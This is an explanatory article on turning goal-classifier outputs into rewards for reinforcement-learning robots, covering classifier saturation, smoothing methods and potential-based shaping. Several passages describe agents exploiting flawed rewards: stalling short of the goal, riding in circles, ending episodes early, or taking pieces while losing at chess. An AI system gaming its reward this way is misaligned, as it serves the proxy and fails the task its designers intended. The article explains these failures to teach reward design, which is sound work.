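# Goal classifiers as shaping rewards in reinforcement learning

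## What does it mean to reward an agent with a goal classifier?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act by trial and error. After each move it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it learns to favor moves that bring more reward. One way to supply the reward is with a goal classifier, a model that takes in a description of the current situation, often a camera image, and outputs the probability that the task is done. The designer trains the model on examples of the finished and unfinished task and derives the reward from its output. Roboticists have used this method since at least 2018.

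Goal classifiers are appealing partly because they output a probability rather than a yes or no. A half-finished task might score 0.2 and a nearly finished one 0.7, which would give the program a signal to follow before it has ever succeeded. But this depends on the output rising along the routes the program can actually take, and the usual training does nothing to ensure that.

### The learning problem

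In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) set a robot arm the task of pushing a mug onto a coaster, both in simulation and on a real arm. In the simulated version, the mug starts somewhere in a 20 by 15 centimetre area of the table, and an attempt succeeds if the mug ends up within 3 centimetres of the target.

The vocabulary for such problems is standard, and Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the usual textbook, set it out at length. The learner is the agent. Everything it cannot change at will is the environment, and that includes the arm's own motors. At each time step the agent receives the state, a description of the situation (here, an image of the table), and picks an action (a small movement of the gripper). A new state follows, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. These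 probabilities are the dynamics. For the mug they include such facts as that it slides when the gripper presses on it and otherwise stays put. The agent normally has to discover this by acting. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and one attempt, from the starting position to success or a time limit, is an episode. (Strictly, a state should contain everything about the past that bears on the future. A single image may fall short of that, for instance when the gripper hides the mug.)

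The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which adds up the rewards still to come and shrinks the later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs fifteen steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs seventeen. Discounting therefore favours the quicker route. Without it, a robot that receives 1 for leaving a maze and 0 for everything else has no incentive to leave quickly, because its total reward is the same however long it takes.

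The last term is value, which is the return the agent can expect from a given state onward under a given policy. Value differs from reward. When a mug is two pushes short of the coaster, the agent may earn no reward, but the state's value is high if the policy is about to push the mug the rest of the way. When the only reward comes at the end, value under the best policy rises with every step toward success, as Murphy's two figures illustrate. An agent that knew those values could look one step ahead and go where the value is highest, but it has to learn them from the rewards.

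### Why a sparse reward is hard to learn from

The most direct reward for the mug task is 1 when the mug is on the coaster and 0 otherwise. This is called a sparse reward because it arrives only when the task is done. In their survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) write it as an indicator of whether the state accomplishes the goal, and note that it is inefficient to learn from.

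The difficulty appears at the start of training, when the policy is close to random. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that every unsuccessful attempt has the same sum of rewards, which here is zero. The learning algorithm receives the same total reward for an episode in which the gripper pushed the mug to within 4 centimetres of the coaster as for one in which it only moved through the air. Until the first success, the rewards give no reason to prefer one action over another. Suppose random pushing succeeds once in 10,000 attempts of fifty steps each. The real arm used by Singh and colleagues took about ninety minutes to complete 6,200 steps, so at that pace the first success would come after roughly five days. Marvin Minsky named this aimless wandering the "plateau problem" in 1961.

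Even after its first success, the agent still has to work out which of its fifty movements brought the mug to the coaster, a problem called credit assignment. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) blame this problem for slow or failed learning in robots today. Sparse rewards are still widely used, partly because many agents now start from a pretrained policy that sometimes succeeds.

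A shaping reward is an extra reward, given before the task is done, that is meant to speed up learning. For the mug, the designer might subtract the distance between mug and coaster from the reward at every step. (Sutton and Barto follow the psychologist B. F. Skinner and instead use "shaping" for a reward that changes as the learner improves.) The agent may pursue the extra reward instead of the task. In Sutton and Barto's example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces finds a way to take them while losing the game. Potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in a function of the state, does not change which policy is best, but an arbitrary bonus might.

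### What the classifier outputs

A goal classifier is a binary classifier: it sorts inputs into two classes, "goal" and "not the goal", by way of a probability. Inside, a neural network first computes an unbounded number, the logit, and the logistic function then squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. In the notation of EPFL's *Classification*, a university course page, with η for the logit,

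p = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), and the other way round, η = log(p / (1 − p)).

To train the network, the designer gives it examples labeled 1 if the task is done and 0 if it isn't. Examples labeled 0 are called negatives. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is −log p for each goal example and −log(1 − p) for each negative, averaged over all the examples, where p is the probability the network assigns to the task being done. If the network assigns 0.9 to a photograph of the mug on the coaster, the loss for that example is 0.11. If it assigns 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss, which amounts to choosing the weights that make the observed labels most probable.

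The classifier's loss treats each example independently, with no term for the order of states or the number of pushes between them. A mug a centimetre short of the goal and a mug at the far edge of the table are both labelled negative.

The designer can read the result off in three ways.

| p | log p | logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −6.91 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
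| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.60 |

The score is whichever of these numbers serves as the reward. Far from the goal, when p rises from 0.001 to 0.01, it gains less than 0.01, while log p and the logit both gain 2.3. Near the goal, log p flattens out too, and only the logit keeps climbing. All three rank the states in the same order, so if one falls on the way to the coaster, the others do too, and switching between them won't fix the problem. The choice affects how large each rise is and, because the return adds up scores over time, which policy comes out best.

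The slope is the change in the score from one state to the states the agent can reach from it. It matters more for learning than the level of the score. *Can Pre-Trained Text-to-Image Models Generate Visual Goals for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) shifts every reward curve from its robot trials to start at zero when comparing them, on the grounds that the relative trend is what matters for training.

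### The basic loop

In outline the procedure is short.

1. Collect goal examples, such as photographs of the mug on the coaster. Singh and colleagues used 80 for each of their real tasks.
2. Collect negatives, which can be images of the table from ordinary unsuccessful attempts.
3. Train the classifier to separate them.
4. Run reinforcement learning, with the score of each state the agent visits as its reward.
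5. Add newly visited states to the training data, retrain the classifier, and go on.

In step 2, *WoVR+* (2026), a robot-learning system, labels every frame from the first success onward as positive, and all earlier frames and all frames of failed attempts as negative. The frame just before success therefore gets the same label as the frame in which the arm first began to move.

In step 4, Singh and colleagues' agent stores its past transitions (state, action, next state) without rewards. It computes the rewards, as log p, each time it uses those transitions to update the policy, so retraining the classifier changes the rewards for old transitions as well as new ones.

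Some methods skip step 5. *WoVR+*, for example, freezes its classifiers before reinforcement learning begins. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for robot learning, adds every state the policy visits to the negatives and retrains the classifier after each iteration, because an agent seeking a high score can reach states that the classifier misclassifies as successes.

### Why not write the reward by hand?

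For a robot that works from images, a hand-written reward needs a separate system to track where things are. Singh and colleagues report that earlier projects used thermal cameras to follow a liquid, motion capture to follow objects, and accelerometers to tell whether a door was open. Each new task needed a new setup. Demonstrations avoid this, but a person has to guide the arm through the whole task, by remote control or by hand, and the robot then learns a method someone already knew.

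Examples of success require much less. A person can put the mug on the coaster by hand and take a picture. With an image generator, even that may be unnecessary. *Can Pre-Trained Text-to-Image Models Generate Visual Goals for Reinforcement Learning?* trained its classifiers on 60 to 80 ordinary images of the scene and an equal number of copies edited to make the task look finished.

A classifier can also cover many goal states at once. Singh and colleagues had a robot put a book into any free slot on a shelf. A single goal photograph would have committed the robot to one slot, wherever its arm started, but a classifier trained on examples of books in several slots can give all of them a high score. Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018) give the same reason in *Visual Foresight* for using classifiers in planning, where the planner can then find any of the possible goal states. Distance to one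 target can't represent several goal states, and it can also measure the wrong thing. When Singh and colleagues rewarded a cloth-draping robot for moving its gripper close to a set point, the gripper went straight there and left the cloth undraped.

### A good slope and a good optimum

Such a reward should meet two separate criteria. Its score should rise along a path to the goal, and the policy with the highest return should reach the goal. Tsao and colleagues similarly require a dense reward to keep the sparse reward's best policy and to guide the learner step by step. Meeting the first criterion doesn't guarantee meeting the second, though the two are easy to confuse. A reward can point toward the coaster at every step and still give the highest return to a policy that never puts the mug on it.

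A classifier reward that rises steadily as the agent nears the goal can still teach it not to finish the task. Suppose the designer rewards the agent at every step with p, the classifier's estimated probability of success, and ends the episode when the mug lands on the coaster. Suppose also that p climbs steadily as the mug approaches and reaches 0.9 at the coaster's edge. From there, one more push earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Holding the mug at the edge earns 0.9 at every step, which with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and no time limit gives a return of 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90, so the best policy never places the mug on the coaster.

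The sparse reward has the opposite defect. Its best policy puts the mug on the coaster as fast as possible, but its slope is zero everywhere except at the last step. A learned score can have flat stretches too. If the gripper starts between the mug and the coaster, it has to travel around to the far side of the mug before it can push it toward the coaster. The mug doesn't move during that detour, so a score that tracks only the mug's position doesn't change. Random exploration may carry the agent across a short flat stretch, but on a long one the agent has no slope to follow, which is the plateau problem Minsky described.

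The two defects also call for different responses. More training may help when the reward has a good optimum but a poor slope, because an agent that succeeds by chance gets a high reward and can learn to repeat what it did. If the slope is good but the optimum is bad, more training makes the problem worse, because the agent gets better at holding the mug at the edge.

Many designers have given up some or all of the gradual increase in reward that p could provide. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) found that p worked reasonably well as a reward but was not always well calibrated, meaning that states with a score of 0.7 were not necessarily successes seven times in ten. It set the reward to zero below a threshold and to p above it. *PAKT* (2026), a robot-learning method for assembly tasks such as inserting a peg or a memory module,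 gives a reward of 1 if p exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. This makes the reward sparse again, though it is computed by a network from camera images rather than by a hand-written test.

Singh and colleagues kept the classifier's graded output as the reward, hoping that its slope would help the agent learn. In their experience, log-probabilities "often increase smoothly as the agent approaches the goal", but they also warn that a neural network can separate the classes so sharply that its score is little better than a sparse reward. The training loss does not favour the smooth outcome. Tsao and colleagues observe that training a classifier to recognise whether a state is a success is in effect an attempt to learn the sparse reward. If the image always shows whether the mug is on the coaster, a classifier that fitted every label perfectly would give every unfinished state a probability of 0, so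 any slope in a real classifier's output must come from something other than the labels.

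## Why would a goal classifier rank states that are not goals?

All non-goal states carry the same label, yet real classifiers often give them different scores. To understand why, we can derive the ideal classifier, the one with the lowest average loss on unlimited data, and check how much of its score is determined by the training examples.

### What the examples determine

Let P(x) be the density of goal examples at a state x, that is, how thickly they cluster there, and let Q(x) be the density of negatives. With equal numbers of both, the share of the cross-entropy loss that comes from x is proportional to

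−P(x) log f(x) − Q(x) log(1 − f(x)),

where f(x) is the probability the classifier outputs. The derivative with respect to f(x) is −P/f + Q/(1 − f), and it equals zero when

f(x) = P(x) / (P(x) + Q(x)), which makes the logit log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The ideal classifier outputs 0.75 where goal examples are three times as dense as negatives. If the designer supplies 80 goal images and 8,000 negatives instead of equal numbers, every logit drops by log 100, or about 4.6, but the slope of the logit stays the same.

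The formula contains no actions, dynamics or neighbouring states. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2019) stress in *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* that, with no restriction on the classifier, its best value at each point depends only on the two densities at that point. Mugs 1 centimetre and 20 centimetres short of the goal region both have P = 0. If the negatives include both positions, both get f = 0, so the ideal score is the same for both. If neither the goal examples nor the negatives include a position, the ratio is 0/0 and any score there fits equally well.

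The labels produce a slope where the densities of goal and non-goal examples overlap. Suppose the person labelling the mug images is inconsistent near the 3-centimetre limit and accepts nine in ten mugs at 2.5 centimetres but only one in ten at 3.5. The ideal classifier's score then rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the mug moves from 3.5 to 2.5 centimetres. This slope doesn't help an agent whose mug is still 15 centimetres away.

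If the goal and negative examples don't overlap, a perfect classifier can be close to a step function. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) prove this in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* by constructing one. Their classifier outputs 0 within a third of the gap from the negatives, outputs 1 within a third of the gap from the goals, and rises smoothly in between. It makes no errors, and its slope is zero at every example. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) point out in *MURAL* that a classifier without suitable regularisation can put a sharp boundary anywhere between the goals and the negatives.

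According to *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), two finite samples from continuous distributions share no points, with probability 1, even if the distributions are identical. A classifier can therefore normally separate the two classes in a finite dataset. Training on a fixed dataset pushes the network toward fitting each example separately, and away from P/(P + Q), however large the dataset is.

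### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the state is a single number x, the mug's position in centimetres along a track. All negatives are at 0 and all goal examples at 10. The classifier's logit is w(x − 5), a straight line that crosses zero halfway between the two groups, and the weight w is its slope. The table compares two weights, with slopes measured per centimetre.

| | w = 1 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|
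| average training loss | 0.0067 | 0.00000000001 |
| p at x = 2 | 0.047 | 0.0000003 |
| slope of p at x = 2 | 0.045 | 0.0000015 |
| slope of log p at x = 2 | 0.95 | 5.0 |
| slope of the logit | 1 | 5 |

Both classifiers separate the examples almost perfectly. With w = 1, pushing the mug from 2 to 3 centimetres raises p from 0.047 to 0.119. With w = 5, the same push raises p by only 0.00005, because the logistic function is nearly flat at logits as low as −15. This flattening is called saturation. Multiplying the reward by a large constant doesn't help much, because it would also multiply the 0.85 that p gains when the mug moves from 4.5 to 5.5 centimetres.

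The slope of log p is w(1 − p), so it doesn't vanish. It grows with w.

The examples barely constrain the rest of the curve. With w = 5, moving the boundary from 5 to 8 centimetres raises the average loss to only 0.00002. There are no examples beyond the goal, and the straight line keeps rising there. With w = 1, a mug's score rises from 0.993 at the goal to 0.9999 at 4 centimetres past it.

A larger w always lowers the loss a little further, so the loss alone doesn't determine w. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves a result for linear classifiers on data that a flat boundary can separate. Under gradient descent, the weights grow without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps t, while their direction approaches that of the boundary with the widest margin. In this example, w is about 0.2 log t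 plus a constant. Getting from w = 1 to w = 5 would take roughly 500 million times as many steps, so in practice the steepness depends on when the designer stops training. Other training algorithms, such as Adam, change which solution the weights approach. A deep network can also sharpen its boundary by changing its features, and may reach the same steepness much sooner.

### The same problem in adversarial networks

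Researchers who build image generators faced this problem first. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator network turns random noise into images, and a discriminator network learns to classify images as real or generated. The generator learns to raise the discriminator's score for its images. When the negatives come from the agent's own attempts, a goal classifier plays the same role as the discriminator. The goal examples correspond to the real images, the visited states to the generated images, and the policy to the generator. Li and colleagues call the two procedures essentially equivalent.

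GAN researchers had noticed that the generator learned worse as the discriminator got better, and Arjovsky and Bottou explained why. The generator's update is the slope of the discriminator's output with respect to the image, multiplied by the response of the image to the generator's weights. If the discriminator is within ε of a perfect one, in both value and slope, the update is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M bounds the response of the image, so the update vanishes as ε shrinks. To check this, they trained a generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze it, and trained a new discriminator against it. The new discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in under 50 steps. After 4,000 steps, the update the generator would have received had shrunk, in the best case, by five orders of magnitude.

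The parallel is inexact because a generator gets its direction by differentiating through the discriminator, while most reinforcement learning agents only receive the scores of the states they reach. A flat p gives neither of them a direction, since the derivative and the difference in score between two states are both close to zero.

GAN designers often respond by training the generator on −log D, where D is the discriminator's output. The equivalent for an agent is a reward of log p. Arjovsky and Bottou found that this change replaces vanishing updates with unstable ones. The slope of log D is the slope of D divided by D, and both are close to zero when the discriminator is good. If both are mostly error, their ratio can take almost any value. Arjovsky and Bottou modelled the two errors as independent noise and showed that the updates then have infinite variance. They admit that independence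 is too strong an assumption, but in their experiments the updates grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved.

The one-dimensional example has the same weakness. Suppose there were a negative at x = 2, and p there doubled from 0.0000003 to 0.0000006. The loss on that negative would rise by only 0.0000003, which would hardly affect training, but log p would rise by 0.69. An agent rewarded with log p can therefore follow differences in log p that the training data barely influenced.

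Zhou and colleagues distinguish the size of the slope from its direction. They tested a GAN with a squared-error loss, which keeps slopes from vanishing, on two-dimensional toy data. The slopes were large enough to use, but their directions looked random and changed with the training settings. Switching from p to log p can likewise restore the slope's size while leaving its direction arbitrary.

Discriminators saturate in reinforcement learning too. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) examined a simulated humanoid that learned to walk by imitating recorded motion, using a discriminator's output as its reward. When the experimenters paused the policy's training and retrained the discriminator, it soon separated the recorded motion from the policy's almost perfectly. Methods of this kind still perform about as well as the alternatives. The paper does not establish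 why, but suggests that the discriminator may never settle during ordinary training because the policy keeps changing the data.

### Methods that smooth the score

Since the loss does not determine the steepness, designers limit it by other means. Early stopping, the simplest method, ends training while w is still moderate, so the slope is whatever the network has reached by then. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the square of the weights, which gives w a finite best value. Both methods constrain the weights without specifying how the score should vary between the examples.

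Label smoothing replaces the labels 0 and 1 with softer ones, such as 0.1 and 0.9. The best logits at the examples are then finite, at −2.2 and 2.2. In the straight-line model this forces a gentle slope, but a flexible network can still jump from 0.1 to 0.9 in one step. *Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines label smoothing in its discriminator with spectral normalisation, which restricts how strongly a layer can stretch its input, and a loss that stops pushing the two classes' logits apart once the gap is large enough.

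Arjovsky and Bottou propose adding random noise to the classifier's inputs, so that the two densities overlap everywhere. The effect on the one-dimensional example is easy to derive. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the goal examples spread into a bell curve around 10 and the negatives into one around 0, and the ideal logit becomes

log(P(x)/Q(x)) = (x² − (x − 10)²) / 2σ² = (10/σ²)(x − 5).

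This is the straight line from the example, with w = 10/σ². Noise of about 3.2 centimetres gives w = 1, and noise of 1.4 centimetres gives w = 5. The slope now comes from the classifier's data, but only because the designer added noise to it. Arjovsky and Bottou note that the type of noise determines the notion of distance. If the designer adds more noise to one coordinate than to another, differences in the noisier coordinate count for less.

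Mixup works on the labels as well as the inputs. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced it for ordinary classification, where it cut one network's error on a standard set of small images from 5.6% to 4.2%. It trains the network on blends of two randomly chosen examples:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the inputs, yᵢ and yⱼ are their labels, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn from the Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every λ is equally likely. As α approaches 0, nearly all blends are close to one of the original examples, and mixup approaches ordinary training. In the one-dimensional example, blending a goal with weight λ and a negative with weight 1 − λ gives a mug at 10λ centimetres with the label λ. The target is therefore p = x/10, a straight line from 0 to 1. The expected target is still a straight line when the labels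 are noisy. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example with two input points, where a quarter of the labels at one and three quarters at the other are positive, and the expected target between them is linear.

A gradient penalty acts on the slope directly. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, add this term to the discriminator's loss:

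10 · (‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²,

where ‖∇D(x̂)‖ is the steepness of the output D at a point x̂. They pick x̂ at random on the straight line between a real and a generated example. The penalty pulls the steepness toward 1 from both sides, so it raises slopes that are too shallow as well as lowering slopes that are too steep. A one-sided version only does the second. The designer also has to choose which number to penalise. A logit can rise by 1 per centimetre for as long as necessary, but p can rise by only 1 in total, so over 10 centimetres its average slope can't exceed 0.1. The unit matters as well, because 1 per centimetre is 100 per metre.

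The next table gives the score that each method favours in the one-dimensional example.

| Method | Setting | Resulting slope, per cm | p at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| weight decay | penalty of 0.0001 w² | logit: 1.9 | 0.003 |
| label smoothing, straight-line logit | labels 0.1 and 0.9 | logit: 0.44 | 0.21 |
| input noise | σ = 2 cm | logit: 2.5 | 0.0006 |
| gradient penalty on the logit | weight 10 | logit: 1.0 | 0.047 |
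| mixup | any α above 0 | p: 0.1 | 0.2 |

In *REBOOT*, Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues (2023) combine mixup with a gradient penalty of weight 10 in a goal classifier that rewards a robot hand for turning objects. They credit the combination with a smoother, more shaped reward.

### Why a smooth slope can still point the wrong way

Reducing saturation doesn't guarantee better learning. In *TAD* (2026), a robot policy learned from a teacher's recorded trajectories, with a discriminator supplying the reward. One variant used the logit as its reward, added weight decay, reused older data and reduced the discriminator's input to eight numbers. Saturation fell, but the policy's success rate was 26.2%, close to its starting rate. This doesn't prove that the slope was misleading, because the variant made all four changes at once and the fault may lie in how the policy was optimised.

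A slope can mislead when the goal examples also differ from the negatives in ways unrelated to the task. Suppose a person placed the mug on the coaster by hand for the goal photographs, with the gripper 10 centimetres away, while in all the negatives the gripper is touching the mug. The widest-margin boundary then gives equal weight to the mug's progress and the gripper's distance from the mug, so withdrawing the gripper by a centimetre raises the logit as much as pushing the mug a centimetre forward. If an episode starts with the gripper withdrawn, the agent must first approach the mug, which lowers the score. Weight decay and early stopping make this slope gentler but don't reverse it, and Li and colleagues use a maze to illustrate how either can produce misleading local peaks.

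The choice of features can hide a difference between states from the classifier or make it the only difference the classifier can use. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) rewards a language model with a logistic classifier that takes eight properties of a response as input, including its helpfulness and length. The paper notes that the kind of discriminator determines which differences can affect the reward. A mug classifier that received only the mug's coordinates would not respond to the gripper's position, but it would also give no reward for reaching the mug.

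Mixup and the gradient penalty have a further problem with images, because both work along straight lines between examples. The straight line between two photographs is a cross-fade. Its midpoint shows two half-transparent mugs, one at the starting position and one on the coaster, which is not a state the arm can produce. Suppose a dark mug sits on a plain white table, and the classifier's p is a weighted sum of pixel values. The classifier fits every blend of one starting image and one goal image, and gives no weight to pixels that are the same in both. When the real mug slides away, it uncovers its starting patch, which is half of the difference between the two images, so p rises to 0.5. It then stays at 0.5 until the mug begins to cover the coaster. The score therefore rises smoothly along the cross-fade but is flat along most of the path the mug actually takes. A deep network with better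 features may do better, but mixup does not train it on images of the mug sliding across the table.

Blending two goals can be worse, because the blend is also labelled 1. If a book may go into either of two slots, the average of the two positions can be at the divider between them. *GenLabel* (2022) analyses a small version of this problem, with one class at −1 and 1 and the other at 0. If mixup blends only points from different classes, the best boundary is at a distance of 1/2 from the centre. Also blending the two outer points with each other moves the boundary in to 7/16, which enlarges the region assigned to the outer class. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) shows that for some datasets the best mixup classifier doesn't minimise the ordinary training loss, although under mild conditions it does.

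The gradient penalty applies only at sampled points. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) argues that this leaves large parts of the space unchecked. An agent that takes a curved route may spend most of its time in those parts.

Zhou and colleagues give the strongest guarantee for any of these methods. They penalise the classifier's steepest slope anywhere, instead of its slope at sampled points. When goals and negatives don't overlap, the best classifier's slope at each negative then points straight at some goal example, and the score rises at a constant rate along the line between them. They confirmed the direction in a small test with ten photographs and ten images of noise. But the line is straight in the state metric, which measures the distance between descriptions of states, so if there is a wall between the agent and that goal example, the slope points into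 the wall.

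## How should the score be turned into a reward?

Singh and colleagues used the classifier's score, log p, as the reward at every step. The alternative is to reward the change in the score from one step to the next. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* uses a locomotion task to compare rewarding the current value of a function of the state with rewarding improvement in that value.

### Paying the score at every step

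When the agent receives the score at every step, its return depends on how long it spends in each state. Holding the mug at the coaster's edge therefore earned more than finishing, because finishing ended the episode. If every episode runs for fifty steps, even after the agent finishes, a mug on the coaster earns 1 a step and holding it at the edge no longer earns more.

In other states, the agent can still earn more by waiting. Suppose fifty steps remain, the agent is in a state with p = 0.5, and the only way to the goal is a thirty-step detour during which p drops to 0.1. Ignoring discounting, staying put earns 25. The detour earns 3 on the way and 20 for the remaining twenty steps on the coaster, or 23 in all. The best policy is therefore to stay put, even though the agent has ample time to reach the goal.

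If an episode can end early, the sign of the reward matters too. The agent receives no reward after the episode ends, so positive rewards encourage it to prolong the episode, while negative rewards encourage it to end the episode sooner. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal et al., 2018) showed both effects in imitation learning, where a discriminator outputs the probability D that an action came from an expert rather than the agent.

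One common reward in that field, −log(1 − D), is never negative. In their example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while another policy goes back from 2 to 1 once before finishing. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of each policy's moves, so the ideal discriminator gives it 0.5. The final move makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the other policy's, so it gets 2/3. The expert never makes the move back, so the discriminator gives it 0, and its reward is also 0. With γ = 0.99, the looping policy still has a higher return than the expert, 2.44 compared with 1.78.

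Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output, D, at 0.5 for every input and trained a simulated one-legged hopper, whose episodes end when it falls. The reward, −log(1 − D), was therefore a constant 0.69 per step and contained no information about the expert. The hopper still reached about a third of the expert's score because it received reward for every step it stayed up. On robot-arm tasks where speed matters, −log(1 − D) failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

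The logarithm of a probability has the opposite bias. Suppose a mug episode also ends when the mug falls off the table, and the mug starts at p = 0.01, three pushes from the table's edge and twenty from the coaster. If log p rises evenly from −4.6 to 0 on the way to the coaster, the rewards add up to about −44. Three pushes toward the edge, at −4.6 each, add up to about −14, so the best policy pushes the mug off the table.

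The logit is negative below p = 0.5 and positive above it, so it encourages the agent to end the episode when it is far from the goal and to linger when it is close. Kostrikov and colleagues describe the first of these effects in a method that uses the discriminator's logit. Early in training, the discriminator can easily tell the policy from the expert, so most rewards are negative, and agents often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

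Subtracting a constant changes the bias without removing it. With a reward of p − 1, holding the mug at the edge earns −0.1 per step, or −10 in total, while finishing earns 0. But falling off the table once again lets the agent avoid further negative rewards by ending the episode. Knox states in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that a constant shift is harmless if all possible trajectories from a given state have the same length. Typical tasks with goal or failure states don't meet this condition.

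Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by treating the end of an episode as a state that lasts forever and has its own learned reward. A goal classifier can do the same by giving the final state's score as the reward at every step after the episode ends. With p as the reward, success is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, compared with 90 for holding the mug at the edge. With log p, a mug on the floor with p = 0.01 adds −460 to the return instead of 0. This removes the bias toward ending or delaying, but the best policy may still avoid a long detour through low-scoring states.

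### Paying the change in the score

Rewarding an agent for moving toward a goal without penalizing it for moving away can teach it to go in circles, a well-known failure. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016) simplifies the problem in a university lecture, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, to a row of positions where each move has a reward of −1 and each move toward the goal adds a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then give a total reward of 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat them forever. If each move away also has an extra penalty of 3, the round trip gives −2, the same as with no bonus.

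Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, the potential, and adds to the task reward R the shaping reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the old state and s′ the new one. Every policy that is best for R + F is then also best for R, and the other way round, whatever the dynamics. The converse is weaker. Any other kind of added reward for transitions may make a worse policy come out best, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

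The proof adds up the shaping rewards along a trajectory, with their discounts. For three steps,

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. After T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero and the sum approaches −Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore lowers the return of every policy by the same amount from a given starting state. This preserves the ranking of policies, and a nearly best policy stays nearly best.

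Suppose the mug is again at the coaster's edge, with Φ = p = 0.9, a task reward of 1 for success and a potential of zero after the episode ends. Holding it there gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009 per step, which adds up to a discounted total of −0.9 over an endless episode. Pushing it onto the coaster gives 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 at once. The total shaping reward is the same either way, so the task reward makes finishing the better choice.

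The theorem holds for any Φ, however poor. Even a potential that slopes away from the goal or is filled with random numbers leaves the best policy unchanged, though it can waste the agent's time. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the theorem does not make every loop free of shaping rewards. Individual steps in a loop can earn a positive amount, but the discounted total of the shaping rewards is the same for every policy.

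### The potential where an episode stops

In an episode that ends after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the return and depends on the final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this term can change which goal the agent prefers. In its example, one goal has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering them from a state with zero potential gives 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ respectively, so the agent prefers the goal with no task reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Omitting the shaping reward on the last step does not fix this, because the potentials of the states just before the two goals can differ in the same way.

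Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends, including when a time limit ends it. The same state can keep its ordinary potential when the agent only passes through it. Otherwise, with γ = 0.99, an agent that ran out of time after fifty steps would keep 61% of its last potential, since γᵀ is 0.61. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) keep the ordinary potential at the time limit in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, but their episodes last up to 324 steps, so only about 4% of it is left.

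A designer who uses a classifier's p as the potential may forget this rule, because p is highest in the states where the potential must be zero.

### What single steps still pay

The guarantee covers sums over whole episodes, whereas a learning algorithm works from single steps or short stretches of them. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the shaping reward into two parts to show what those steps contain:

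F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′).

The first part measures progress. The second is a small reward or penalty at every step, even if nothing moves, and its sign is opposite to that of the potential. The table gives F for the three possible scores, with γ = 0.99, zero potential at the end of the episode and no task reward included.

| Step | Φ = p | Φ = log p | Φ = logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing moves, p = 0.01 | −0.0001 | +0.046 | +0.046 |
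| p rises from 0.01 to 0.02 | +0.0098 | +0.73 | +0.74 |
| mug falls off the table from p = 0.01 | −0.01 | +4.61 | +4.60 |
| nothing moves, p = 0.9 | −0.009 | +0.001 | −0.022 |
| mug lands on the coaster from p = 0.9 | −0.90 | +0.11 | −2.20 |

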